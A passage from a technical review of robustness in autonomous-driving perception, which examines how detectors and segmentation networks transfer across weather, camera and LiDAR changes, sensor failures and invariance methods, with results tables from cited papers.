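When choosing between detectors, their ranking matters more than how much performance each one loses. A simulated test with the wrong fog density would still be useful if the detectors that do best in it also do best in real fog. Neither of Xie and colleagues' checks tests this. Testing it would require real and simulated scores for many detectors, on roads similar enough that weather is the main difference.

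Scores on simulated weather also can't show how much content real weather destroys, since the designer chose how dense to make the fog or snow. Human labels are more direct evidence. Annotators for both ACDC and MUSES mark pixels whose content they can't make out. If a detector fails only in those regions, a better training objective is unlikely to help much, but another sensor might.

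## What changes when the camera or LiDAR changes?

Changing the camera can reduce a detector's accuracy far more than fog does, even in clear weather. Much of the loss comes from placing objects at the wrong distance or, with LiDAR, drawing boxes of the wrong size. Using a few facts about the new sensor or the local cars can often recover much of it.

A carmaker may replace a sensor with another model or mount it elsewhere on the vehicle, and a sensor may also fail during a drive. Most evidence on replaced and moved sensors comes from training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. Each dataset has its own vehicles and streets, so these tests don't separate the effects of the sensor model, its position and the streets.

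### A different camera

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran such tests in *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*. They used BEVDepth, a camera detector that estimates distances in the image before placing objects on a BEV map. The table gives mAP for vehicles on the test dataset. This version of mAP counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, measured along the ground, so distance errors lower it directly.

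| Transfer | No adjustment | CAM-Convs | DG-BEV | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Waymo | 4.0 | 4.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 3.2 | 3.8 | 30.3 | 47.5 |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 11.2 | 14.5 | 28.7 | 60.2 |
| Lyft to nuScenes | 10.2 | 9.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 |

Without adjustment, the detector scores 75–93% below one trained on the test dataset. CAM-Convs, network layers that receive the camera parameters along with the image, close at most 7% of that gap. DG-BEV, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose, closes 36–61%.

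DG-BEV's most important step is to normalise distances. Its network predicts the distance at which a reference camera would show the car at the same size. For square pixels, this is

$$d_{\text{ref}}=d\cdot\frac{f_{\text{ref}}}{f},$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the reference focal length is 1,000 pixels, the network should predict 30 metres for a 50-pixel car from either camera in the earlier focal-length example, and the software then multiplies the second camera's prediction by 1.25 to get 37.5 metres. On the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo, this step alone raised mAP from 4.0 to 27.2.

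CAM-Convs and DG-BEV both use the focal length, but DG-BEV has a built-in rule for how to use it, while CAM-Convs leave the network to learn one. A dataset recorded with one set of cameras contains little variation to learn this from, which probably explains the small gains from CAM-Convs.

However, focal length can't explain all of the loss. Transfers between nuScenes and Lyft still lose at least 75%, even though their cameras have similar focal lengths.

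### A moved camera

*Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (2024) isolates the effect of mounting position by moving only the cameras in CARLA, a driving simulator. Changing their height lowered mAP by up to 67%.

The paper attributes this to the longer line of sight from a higher camera. But raising a camera from 1.5 to 2 metres adds only about 4 centimetres to its distance from a point on the road 20 metres ahead.

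A more likely cause is that the car appears at a different height in the image. On a flat road, a level camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels, mounted at height $h$, shows a point on the road at distance $d$ as $fh/d$ pixels below the horizon. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the wheels of a car 20 metres away appear 75 pixels below the horizon from the lower camera and 100 pixels below it from the higher one. A detector trained with the lower camera would associate 100 pixels with a distance of 15 metres.

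Varied training images can reduce this dependence. DG-BEV warps its training images to imitate small camera rotations. On the transfer from nuScenes to Lyft, adding random changes of pitch (tilting the camera up or down) to the distance normalisation raised mAP from 24.2 to 29.3. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that these changes partly make up for a difference in camera height. Waymo's cameras differ from those of nuScenes mainly in the horizontal direction they face. On Waymo, the smallest pitch changes raised mAP from 27.2 to 28.4, but the largest lowered it to 24.7.

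The 2024 paper's own method, UDGA, uses the overlap between neighbouring cameras. It uses the estimated distance of a point in one image to compute where the neighbouring camera should see that point and how far away it should be. It then penalises any disagreement with the distance estimated from the second image. In the transfer from Lyft to nuScenes, UDGA reached 28.1 mAP, against 26.8 for DG-BEV. It led by more on a broader detection score, 0.421 against 0.374, but about three quarters of that lead came from better estimates of the cars' headings. The average position error was nearly the same for both methods, so the constraint doesn't seem to have improved distance estimates much beyond DG-BEV's.

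### What a different LiDAR records

A LiDAR's beam count determines how finely it samples an object. The KITTI dataset was recorded with a 64-beam LiDAR covering 28 degrees vertically. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists 32 beams over 27 degrees for nuScenes. If the beams are evenly spaced, the gaps between them at 50 metres are about 0.4 metres for KITTI and 0.8 metres for nuScenes. A car 1.5 metres tall then gets roughly four rows of points from the KITTI sensor and two from the nuScenes sensor. Waymo's data contain about ten times as many points per car as nuScenes data.

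The scan pattern matters too. Argoverse, another driving dataset, uses two stacked 32-beam LiDARs. This setup also has 64 beams, but they lie close together in pairs, so many of them measure almost the same part of an object.

Mounting height changes both the coordinates of the points and where the beams land. If a network's input gives height relative to the sensor, a flat road is at −1.7 metres for a LiDAR mounted at 1.7 metres and at −2 metres for one mounted at 2 metres. Adding the mounting height to each point's vertical coordinate corrects this but doesn't change where the beams land. A beam pointing 5 degrees downwards reaches the road after 19 metres from the lower mount and 23 metres from the higher one.

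LiDARs also record intensity, the strength of each echo. If one sensor reports it from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 255, a network trained on the first will receive values far outside its training range from the second. Rescaling corrects the units, but the two sensors may still respond differently to the same surface. Leaving intensity out avoids the problem but discards information such as the contrast between lane paint and asphalt.

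A developer can imitate a sensor with fewer beams by removing points from dense training scans. *Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* describes two such methods. LiDAR Distillation creates sparser copies of the scans and aligns what the network learns from both versions. DTS randomly resamples the beams while a student network learns from a teacher. Imitating a denser sensor is harder because the developer would have to guess the extra points.

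Resampling every LiDAR scan to the same number of points doesn't reproduce another sensor's beam pattern, and it can make detection worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried it with the detector PIXOR, testing on KITTI. Resampling raised bird's-eye-view average precision from 10.0 to 23.8 when they trained PIXOR on Waymo, but lowered it from 30.3 to 12.6 when they trained on nuScenes.

### Car size and the transfer loss

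For their main experiments, Wang, Chen and colleagues used PointRCNN, a LiDAR detector that already resamples its input to a fixed number of points. A detection counted only if the overlap between the predicted and true 3D boxes was at least 70% of their combined volume. The table gives average precision for cars that are within 70 metres and no more than moderately hidden.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo |
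|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 68.9 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| nuScenes | 10.7 | 21.2 | 30.8 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 |

The detector trained on the sparse scans in nuScenes does better on the dense scans in Waymo than on nuScenes itself. Dense scans at test time can therefore help even if the training scans were sparse.

When Wang, Chen and colleagues lowered the required overlap on KITTI to below 40%, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The detectors trained elsewhere had located the cars, but their boxes were inaccurate. The average car measures 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 metres in KITTI and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 metres in Waymo. Even when perfectly aligned, a box of the average Waymo size overlaps the average KITTI car by only 53%, which is too little to meet the original overlap requirement.

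A LiDAR usually hits only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. When it has only points from the car's rear, the best estimate of the length depends on which cars are common locally. If the mix of car sizes changes, the best estimate for the same points changes too.

To measure the effect, Wang, Chen and colleagues gave each detected car its true size but kept the predicted position and heading. The Waymo detector's score on KITTI rose from 13.2 to 60.6. KITTI's own detector also gained, from 68.9 to 72.6, so the gap between the two shrank from 55.7 points to 12.0. From KITTI to Waymo, the gap shrank from 55.6 to 11.4. Box size therefore accounts for about four fifths of the loss between these two datasets.

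A developer may know the average size of cars in a new country without knowing the true size of each one. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried two ways to use this average. One adds the difference between the average car sizes in the target and training data to the size of each predicted box. The other, statistical normalisation, resizes the cars in the training scans, including the LiDAR points on them, and then fine-tunes the detector on the altered scans. They also tried fine-tuning on ten labelled scenes from the target dataset.

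| Transfer | No adjustment | Resized predictions | Resized training cars | Ten labelled scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Waymo | 12.3 | 13.1 | 49.4 | 55.3 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 13.2 | 3.7 | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 8.3 | 6.8 | 16.4 | 12.5 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 10.7 | 27.3 | 31.0 | 45.5 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 13.7 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| nuScenes to Waymo | 30.8 | 26.2 | 32.2 | 47.0 |

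Resizing the training cars helps a lot whenever KITTI is the source or target dataset. Resizing the predicted boxes often fails because the detector already adjusts them slightly to the new cars, so adding the full size difference overcorrects.

Between nuScenes and Waymo, whose cars have similar average sizes, the size correction does little. Even using the true sizes would close only 7% of the gap on nuScenes and 36% on Waymo. The finding also depends on the strict overlap rule. In the camera tests above, mAP compared only object centres, so wrong sizes could not have caused those losses directly.

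Car sales figures can replace the dataset averages, but less reliably. They raised the score from KITTI to Waymo only to 22.9, compared with 49.4 using the dataset averages. One reason is that US cars were 0.14 metres wider than German ones in the sales data, while Waymo's boxes are 0.49 metres wider than KITTI's. KITTI dates from 2011 and may contain older, narrower cars. Part of the difference could also come from how annotators draw boxes, such as whether they include the mirrors.

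### Different labelling rules

The definition of a car also differs between datasets. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that Waymo labels all kinds of vehicles as cars, so a detector trained on Waymo tends to label trucks as cars, which count as false detections on KITTI. Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pick-ups as cars, but nuScenes labels some of them as trucks.

As with the pick-up trucks earlier, a better encoder would not fix the mismatch between labels. The developer can try to map both sets of labels to common classes. But where one dataset merges classes that the other separates, someone has to relabel the vehicles.

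### A failing sensor

When one sensor fails, a detector that combines sensors can lose much more accuracy than that sensor contributed. Zhang and colleagues removed LiDAR or camera data from nuScenes and compared several such detectors. The table gives each detector's mean average precision (mAP). Modality dropout removes one sensor at random during training, here in half of the examples. MEFormer is a larger detector with components designed for sensor failures.

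| Available data | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with modality dropout | Grace-BEV | MEFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66.9 | 56.1 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
| Only four LiDAR beams | 41.2 | 18.1 | 46.9 | 54.3 |
| Narrowed LiDAR view | 20.2 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 49.9 |
| No LiDAR | 0.0 | 12.1 | 32.8 | 41.0 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 44.1 | 63.6 | 62.1 |

Without LiDAR, BEVFusion detects nothing, although a camera-only detector scores 32.6 on the same images. Modality dropout alone is a poor remedy because it raises the score by 12.1 points when the LiDAR is missing but lowers it by 10.8 when all sensors work.

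Grace-BEV also uses modality dropout, but it starts from a camera pathway that works without LiDAR and then learns to combine the sensors. A small router uses the LiDAR features to set the mix of two versions of the camera features, one that relies on LiDAR for distances and one that doesn't. The average weight on the LiDAR-dependent version fell from 0.81 with normal scans to 0.49 with none. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole system at once instead, it scored 41.6 with all data and 4.8 without LiDAR.

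Training a model to handle the loss of one sensor doesn't prepare it to lose the other. When only the cameras were removed during training, Grace-BEV scored 5.2 without LiDAR. When only the LiDAR was removed during training, it scored 34.8 without cameras instead of 63.6.

Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, found a similar limit for MapTR, a network that draws lane boundaries and other road features. They added modality dropout, data augmentation and a new module for combining the sensors. These changes raised the share of its normal score that the network kept from 79% to 93% with failing cameras, and from 58% to 79% with failing cameras and LiDAR interference. But when the camera and LiDAR data were spatially misaligned, the share fell from 69% to 63%, or to 57% with modality dropout alone. Training with missing sensor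 data evidently didn't prepare the network for data that put objects in the wrong place.

Many faults affect only part of a sensor's view. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, give the example of a water droplet that spoils a small patch of an image. A system that assigns one trust score to the whole camera must either use the damaged patch or discard good pixels. Their network estimates the reliability of each region and gives unreliable regions less weight before combining the sensors. To train it, they add artificial faults and record exactly which pixels or LiDAR cells each fault damages. They report better driving than comparable systems in the CARLA simulator, but these tests can't show whether the estimates also work for faults that weren't simulated.

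### When to ignore the sensor and when to use its properties

A developer should train a model to ignore a sensor property if the correct output for a given measurement doesn't depend on that property. If it does, the model needs to know the property's value.

| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Slight colour tint, sensor noise | Ignore |
| Fewer LiDAR beams, with enough points left on the object | Mostly ignore, by training on thinned scans |
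| Focal length, mounting position, intensity units | Convert to a common reference |
| Local car sizes, labelling rules | Supply local averages or labels |
| Failed or damaged sensor | Estimate reliability and reweight |

How easily a network can tell two sensors apart is a poor guide to which differences hurt transfer. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the dataset from the LiDAR points on a single car, and it was almost always right. Box sizes alone identified the dataset less reliably, but differences in them caused more of the transfer loss. If an encoder is trained to hide every trace of the sensor, many of the differences it removes might therefore be harmless.

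Converting data to a common reference can also make it safer to ignore the remaining differences between sensors. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that training the encoder to remove focal-length information from its features helped a little, but only after they had normalised the distances.

Conversion works only if the recorded calibration values are correct. If a knock tilts a camera by one degree and the software still uses the old calibration, the estimated positions of objects 50 metres away will be off by almost 0.9 metres. The conversion doesn't detect this error, so the system needs a separate check, such as the LiDAR comparison described earlier.

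## Do invariance and bottleneck methods help in driving perception?

Invariance methods help somewhat in driving perception. The part of a method meant to provide invariance adds about 1 to 3 points in the comparisons that come closest to isolating it. Replacing the backbone, the large network that computes the features, with one pre-trained on far more varied images has added more than 20 points. Few studies have tested bottleneck penalties on driving tasks, and the one described below concerns steering.

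### Suppressing style in feature covariances

In pixel labelling, a network assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. The usual score, mIoU, is the area where prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either covers, computed for each class and then averaged.

*RobustNet* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2021) trains on a single environment, so it cannot compare environments. Instead, it trains the network to be insensitive to chosen transformations, namely changes in colour and blur.

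An early layer of the network turns an image into many channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Instance normalisation subtracts each channel's average over the image and divides by its standard deviation. What remains is the covariance between channels, or how strongly two of them respond in the same places. Earlier work on transferring artistic styles had found that these covariances carry colour and texture. They also carry content, so setting all of them to zero could blur the boundaries of objects. Choi and colleagues therefore select which ones to suppress:

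1. Train for five epochs with instance normalisation only.
2. Compute the covariances for each training image and for a copy with altered colours and blur.
3. For each pair of channels, measure how much the two values differ, and average over the images.
4. Sort the pairs into three groups by this sensitivity and leave the least sensitive group alone.
5. For the rest of training, penalise the size of the covariances in the other two groups.

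Suppose one pair of channels has a covariance of 0.6 in the original image and 0.2 in the altered copy, so the variance of the two values is 0.04. Another pair has covariances of 0.50 and 0.48, with a variance of 0.0001. The penalty would suppress the first pair's covariance but not the second's.

The table gives mIoU for a ResNet-50 network trained on GTA5, a set of labelled images from a video game, and tested on three sets of real street images. Each score is an average of three runs.

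| Training | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | GTA5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 73.5 |
| With instance normalisation | 33.9 | 32.3 | 37.8 | 72.9 |
| Suppressing all covariances | 33.2 | 32.7 | 37.4 | 72.1 |
| Suppressing sensitive covariances | 36.6 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 72.1 |

The score on real images rises by 10 points on average, with 7.2 from instance normalisation and 2.7 from selective suppression. Suppressing every covariance does no better than normalisation alone, so it matters which covariances are suppressed. Augmentation can't explain the difference, because all the networks, including the ordinary one, were trained with random colour changes and blur.

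Instance normalisation is a simple way to build in invariance. It normalises each image's features using their own mean and standard deviation, so a uniform loss of contrast largely cancels in the early layers, even in weather the network was not trained on.

Training on Cityscapes, which consists mostly of German streets, gave a similar split. The average on BDD100K and Mapillary rose from 48.3 to 52.8 with normalisation and to 54.7 with selective suppression, while the score on Cityscapes itself fell by 1.1 points.

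### Lightly adapted foundation models

These scores are now far out of date. In *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) froze several large pre-trained vision models and trained only a new segmentation head on GTA5. With DINOv2, the average over the same three real datasets was 61.1, compared with 47.1 for the best earlier specialised method in their comparison, which used an older backbone. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, calls the move to such models a "paradigm change". Not every large model works well when frozen, though, and MAE scored only 43.0.

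Wei and colleagues also propose a way to adapt a frozen model slightly, which they call Rein. Between layers, it adds a small correction to the features $f_i$ that layer $i$ has computed:

$$f_{i+1}=L_{i+1}(f_i+\Delta f_i).$$

The layers $L$ stay fixed. To compute the correction, Rein compares each patch of the image with a set of learned vectors, called tokens, and weights each token by its similarity to the patch, with the weights adding up to 1. A small network then turns the weighted tokens and the patch's features into the correction. Rein discards the first token's contribution, so most of the weight can go to that token when a patch needs little change. Rein trains about 3 million parameters in the backbone instead of 304 million.

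The table compares ways of training two backbones on GTA5, again with mIoU averaged over the three real datasets.

| Training | DINOv2 | EVA02 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole backbone | 61.7 | 60.9 |
| Whole backbone, best of three style augmentations | 61.6 | 61.2 |
| Frozen backbone | 61.1 | 56.2 |
| LoRA, a general method for light adaptation | 62.7 | 55.5 |
| Rein | 64.3 | 63.6 |

Rein uses the ordinary segmentation loss, which does not reward invariance. Its advantage probably comes from leaving most of the pre-trained features intact, whereas training 304 million parameters on game images may not preserve them. The style augmentations, which researchers developed for older networks, add at most 0.3 points here.

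More varied training data helped Rein more than any of these choices. Its score on Cityscapes was 66.4 after training on GTA5 alone, 68.1 with a second synthetic dataset, and 78.4 with a third, UrbanSyn. Adding a sixteenth of the Cityscapes training set, or about 186 labelled images, raised the score to 82.5.

Several successors add components that are meant to make the features invariant. FADA splits DINOv2's features into coarse and fine detail and adapts them separately. SIFR, the newest, comes from Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*. It combines frozen CLIP and DINOv2 features, converts them to spatial frequencies and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each frequency. Later in the network, it normalises the features D with the mean and standard deviation of their low-frequency part:

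$$\tilde D=\frac{D-\mu_{\text{low}}}{\sigma_{\text{low}}+\epsilon}.$$

The reasoning is that weather and lighting mostly change slowly varying patterns across an image, while the outlines of objects consist of fine detail.

The table gives the scores Bai and colleagues report. The first three columns are for models trained on GTA5. The other four are for models trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC, the real bad-weather images described earlier.

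| Method | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Snow | Night | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet | 36.6 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 49.8 | 24.3 | 64.3 | 56.0 |
| Rein | 66.4 | 60.4 | 66.1 | 70.6 | 55.9 | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| FADA | 68.2 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 73.5 | 57.4 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| SIFR | 71.3 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 57.9 | 83.7 | 74.2 |

(Wei and colleagues report 70.6 at night and 76.4 in fog for Rein on ACDC, so scores are comparable only within one table.)

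Little of this progress comes from SIFR's frequency components. After training on Cityscapes, SIFR averages 73.0 on BDD100K and Mapillary. In an ablation that removes both components, it still averages 70.9, above Rein's 68.8. Replacing the low-frequency normalisation with plain instance normalisation lowers the score by only 0.5 points. SIFR also learns its frequency weights through ordinary training on a single dataset, so the network gets no information about which frequencies differ between environments.

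### Training on clear days and testing in bad weather

In the standard test for object detection, developers train a detector only on clear daytime images, then measure its mAP on clear nights, rain at dusk, rain at night and fog by day. The clear-day detector in earlier examples comes from this test. Because there is only one training environment, methods rely on augmentation, pre-training or a designer's assumptions about what varies.

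Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, tested whether a detector picks up a colour shortcut under these conditions. Buses and trucks in street images are mostly white. They cropped the images to these vehicles, removed images with many other objects, and built four datasets in which 75%, 80%, 85% or 90% of trucks were white. Taken literally, the paper's description gives buses the same share of white vehicles, but they were presumably meant to have the opposite mix, because otherwise colour could not separate the classes. They trained and tested a detector on each dataset, then tested it again on the original images, which lacked the added bias.

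As the link between colour and class strengthened from 0.75 to 0.9, truck accuracy on the biased data rose by 4.2%, and mAP for trucks on the unbiased data fell by 21%. Li and colleagues don't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes.

With equal numbers of buses and trucks, colour alone would carry 0.19 bits about the class at 0.75 and 0.53 bits at 0.9. The detector evidently relied more on colour when colour was more informative, which is what theory predicts for ordinary training. The size of the effect is less certain, because choosing vehicles by colour may also have changed which truck models were in the data.

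### The causal visual prompts

The proposed remedy, Cauvis, adds learned vectors called prompts to every layer of a frozen DINOv2 and combines them with the image features. A second branch converts features to spatial frequencies and keeps the high ones, which include contours. This branch should therefore discard much of the information that a large surface is white.

Li and colleagues argue that the prompts approximate a back-door adjustment, a formula from causal inference:

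$$P(\hat y\,|\,do(X))=\sum_z P(\hat y\,|\,X,z)\,P(z).$$

Here $z$ is a confounder, something that affects both the image and the label. The formula averages the prediction over all values of $z$, weighted by their overall frequencies, so that the link between $z$ and the label in the training data no longer matters.

The argument depends on causal features producing the strongest patterns in the network's attention and shortcuts producing weak ones. The side of a white truck is a strong pattern, so this may not hold for the shortcut in the Cauvis experiment. Cauvis also has no loss term for invariance. It trains its prompts with ordinary detection loss on clear-day images, and that loss is no higher for a shortcut than for a stable feature if both work equally well in training.

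The main evidence for Cauvis is its mAP on the standard test, given here for two detectors, one of which is called DINO but is unrelated to the DINOv2 backbone. Li and colleagues also show a white bus that Cauvis labelled correctly and several competing methods labelled as a truck. They don't describe a test on the colour-biased datasets, which would have been the most direct check.

| Detector and backbone | Clear day | Fog | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night |
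|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standard | 56.2 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 28.0 | 14.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, DINOv2 | 72.6 | 50.6 | 55.4 | 59.0 | 43.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, DINOv2 and Cauvis | 72.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 44.1 |
| DINO, DINOv2 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 57.0 | 42.2 |
| DINO, DINOv2 and Cauvis | 73.7 | 56.5 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 47.6 |

With Faster R-CNN, the average over the four unseen conditions rises from 27.9 to 54.0. The backbone accounts for 24.2 points of this increase and Cauvis for 1.9. Adding Cauvis hardly changes the clear-day score, so those 1.9 points look like a gain in robustness.

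With the DINO detector, Cauvis adds 6.4 points in the unseen conditions but also 6.8 on clear days, so most of the gain in unseen conditions looks like better detection in general. The size of that gain is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists the frozen baseline's average as 54.1 instead of 51.1. Using that baseline would reduce the gain to 3.4 points. In that table, an ordinary prompt method without the causal design or the frequency branch reaches 56.4, compared with 57.5 for Cauvis. Removing the Fourier transform from Cauvis also gives 56.4.

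The largest reported lead for Cauvis over earlier methods is 31.4 points, in rain at dusk. The same detector with a frozen DINOv2 but without Cauvis already leads by 23.8 points.

### Other detectors on the same test

On older backbones, training methods can still make a large difference. Lee and colleagues train a detector with feature distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's features. Their detector averages 38.3 over the four unseen conditions, 11.1 points above their Faster R-CNN baseline. But in tests by Li and colleagues, a frozen DINOv2 without any such training averages 52.1.

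*RT-SDGOD* (2026) offers one of the cleaner comparisons because its detector matches the baseline, RF-DETR-L, in size and inference compute. The detector gains 5.5 points over the baseline in rain at night, 3.6 in rain at dusk, 1.7 in fog and 1.6 on clear nights. The average gain over all five conditions is 2.5 points, so it gains almost nothing on clear days.

*Prototype-Anchored Generalized Manifold Regression for Unknown-Domain Object Detection* (2026) also compares methods on the same backbone, but its baseline is the best earlier method rather than ordinary training. With Faster R-CNN, its method raises the score in rain at night from 24.5 to 28.1. With GLIP-T, a model trained on images and text, it beats the previous best by 2.3 points on clear nights and 4.4 in fog.

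### Steering with a bottleneck

In end-to-end steering, a network computes the steering angle directly from the camera image. *Task-Driven Domain-Agnostic Learning with Information Bottleneck for Autonomous Steering* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where a developer has plenty of data from known environments or a simulator but little from the place where the car will drive.

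One steering method uses two kinds of features. Features that work in every environment can be learned from plentiful data, while a small adapter network extracts those that apply only in the target environment. The training loss combines a sufficiency term, which keeps the information needed for steering, with an invariance term, which limits information about the environment in the shared representation. The training data also include images redrawn in another environment's style to help separate the two kinds of features.

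The environment-specific part is there because the right steering angle can depend on where the car is. If the new car's camera sits 20 centimetres further left than the old one, the lane appears shifted in the image even when the car is centred. If the code contains no information about the camera, the network would steer to correct an error that doesn't exist. As in the focal-length example, the model needs information about the camera, and here it can learn this from some target data the developer has.

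Shen and colleagues report improvements of up to 19.16% over other domain adaptation methods and up to 4.9% over methods for adapting to a new task. These best-case figures compare whole systems. The method changes the loss, the architecture, the selection of training data and the images themselves, so the figures don't show how much the bottleneck contributes. The method also learns from the target domain, so the results provide little evidence of how it would perform in an unseen environment.

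### Augmentation and pre-training as rivals

Li and colleagues also tested Cityscapes-trained detectors on the 15 simulated corruptions at their highest severity. All the detectors in the table are versions of Faster R-CNN.

| Training | Clean mAP | Average mAP on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.2 | 15.4 |
| AugMix, a general augmentation | 39.5 | 18.1 |
| OA-Mix, which augments objects and background separately | 42.7 | 20.8 |
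| OA-DG, a full training method with OA-Mix | 43.4 | 21.8 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 44.0 | 29.3 |
| Frozen DINOv2 and Cauvis | 54.6 | 35.6 |

The best augmentation adds 5.4 points on corrupted images, the rest of the OA-DG method adds another point, and DINOv2 alone does better than both. None of these augmentations imitates a particular kind of weather as closely as the simulators in earlier sections do, so a developer with a good fog simulator could probably gain more than the table shows.

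Large-scale pre-training doesn't protect against every kind of image corruption. In a pixel-labelling test by Wei and colleagues, Rein with its foundation model scored 63.8 in severe simulated snow, against 55.4 for HGFormer, an earlier transformer method. But with severe Gaussian noise, Rein scored 6.2 and HGFormer 27.2. Averaged over all the corruptions, the two were almost equal, at 60.0 and 59.4.

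### Rivals that use more than one image

An invariance method tries to remove signs of fog or dirt from the code. The reliability weights of Tao and colleagues, described earlier, depend on such signs. Their network predicts a variance $V$ for each region of the camera and LiDAR features and multiplies the features by a gate of the form

$$e^{-\eta V},$$

where η is a learned constant. With η = 1, a region with a variance of 0.1 keeps 90% of its strength and one with a variance of 3 keeps 5%. This can help when an image has lost information, because the other sensor may still have it. They compare their system with other ways of fusing sensors, so the results don't show whether an encoder trained for invariance would need the gate less.

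Earlier frames can also replace missing content. Zhuo and colleagues predict the current bird's-eye-view features from the previous ones and the car's own motion, then use the current image to correct the prediction. In their diagnostic test with noisy images, the overlap score for vehicles was 15.5 with a single frame, 22.3 when the network merged old and new features directly, and 30.1 when it predicted the current features from past ones. Training includes an invariance term, which penalises any difference between the features recovered from a corrupted image and those of its clean version. Past frames supply information that this term alone could not, although a prediction based on them cannot include a car that suddenly enters the scene.

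A developer who has unlabelled images of the target weather can also adapt the network before using it. *ICM* (2026) adapts a network with a DINOv3 backbone, a successor to DINOv2, from Cityscapes to ACDC and reports a gain of more than 1.9 points over earlier adaptation methods. *Rein++* (2025) extends Rein to adaptation.

Adaptation during use means updating the network as the car drives into new weather. Instance normalisation already adapts in a small way, because it recomputes its statistics for every image. None of the studies above compares an invariance method with one that updates the network's weights during a drive, so it is unclear which would work better.

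### Which shifts benefit most?

If invariance mainly corrects changes in appearance, its gains should be large when colours or contrast change and small when detail disappears. The simulated corruptions test this best because the scenes and labels stay the same. The table shows how much mAP Cauvis adds to Faster R-CNN with a frozen DINOv2.

| Test images | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on BDD100K |
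|---|---|---|
| Clean | +10.6 | +2.1 |
| Contrast | +10.6 | +2.9 |
| Brightness | +10.5 | +2.9 |
| Fog | +9.3 | +3.5 |
| Snow | +4.6 | +1.7 |
| Gaussian noise | +2.3 | +1.0 |

The gains are concentrated in simulated fog and changes in contrast or brightness. On Cityscapes, however, none of these gains exceeds the gain on clean images, so they may just reflect a better detector. The BDD100K results are better evidence of robustness because the gain in fog is 1.4 points larger than the gain on clean images.

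This pattern does not appear in real weather. In the ACDC scores that Bai and colleagues collect, RobustNet beats instance normalisation alone by 5.6 points in rain and 3.1 at night, but by only 0.5 in fog and 0.2 in snow. The detector in *RT-SDGOD* gains most in rain at night, as do two detectors in *VFM4SDG* (2026) that receive extra features from foundation models. With Faster R-CNN, Cauvis gains least in rain at night. With the DINO detector, its Fourier transform lowers the score in that condition by 0.9 points but raises it by 1.5 to 1.9 in the other three.

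Rain at night changes colours and hides detail, and images of rainy nights also show different streets and traffic. A large gain on these images could mean that a method corrects the colours or that it makes better use of faint traces of cars. *VFM4SDG* attributes most of the performance loss under severe shifts to missed objects, which is consistent with either explanation.

A more decisive test would train the same frozen backbone with and without an invariance term, using the same weather augmentation, and report the difference for each weather condition. Bai and colleagues' ablation keeps the backbones fixed but covers only BDD100K and Mapillary, not the four weather conditions in ACDC. None of these driving studies compares results with and without IRM, or with and without a bottleneck penalty on detection or pixel labelling.
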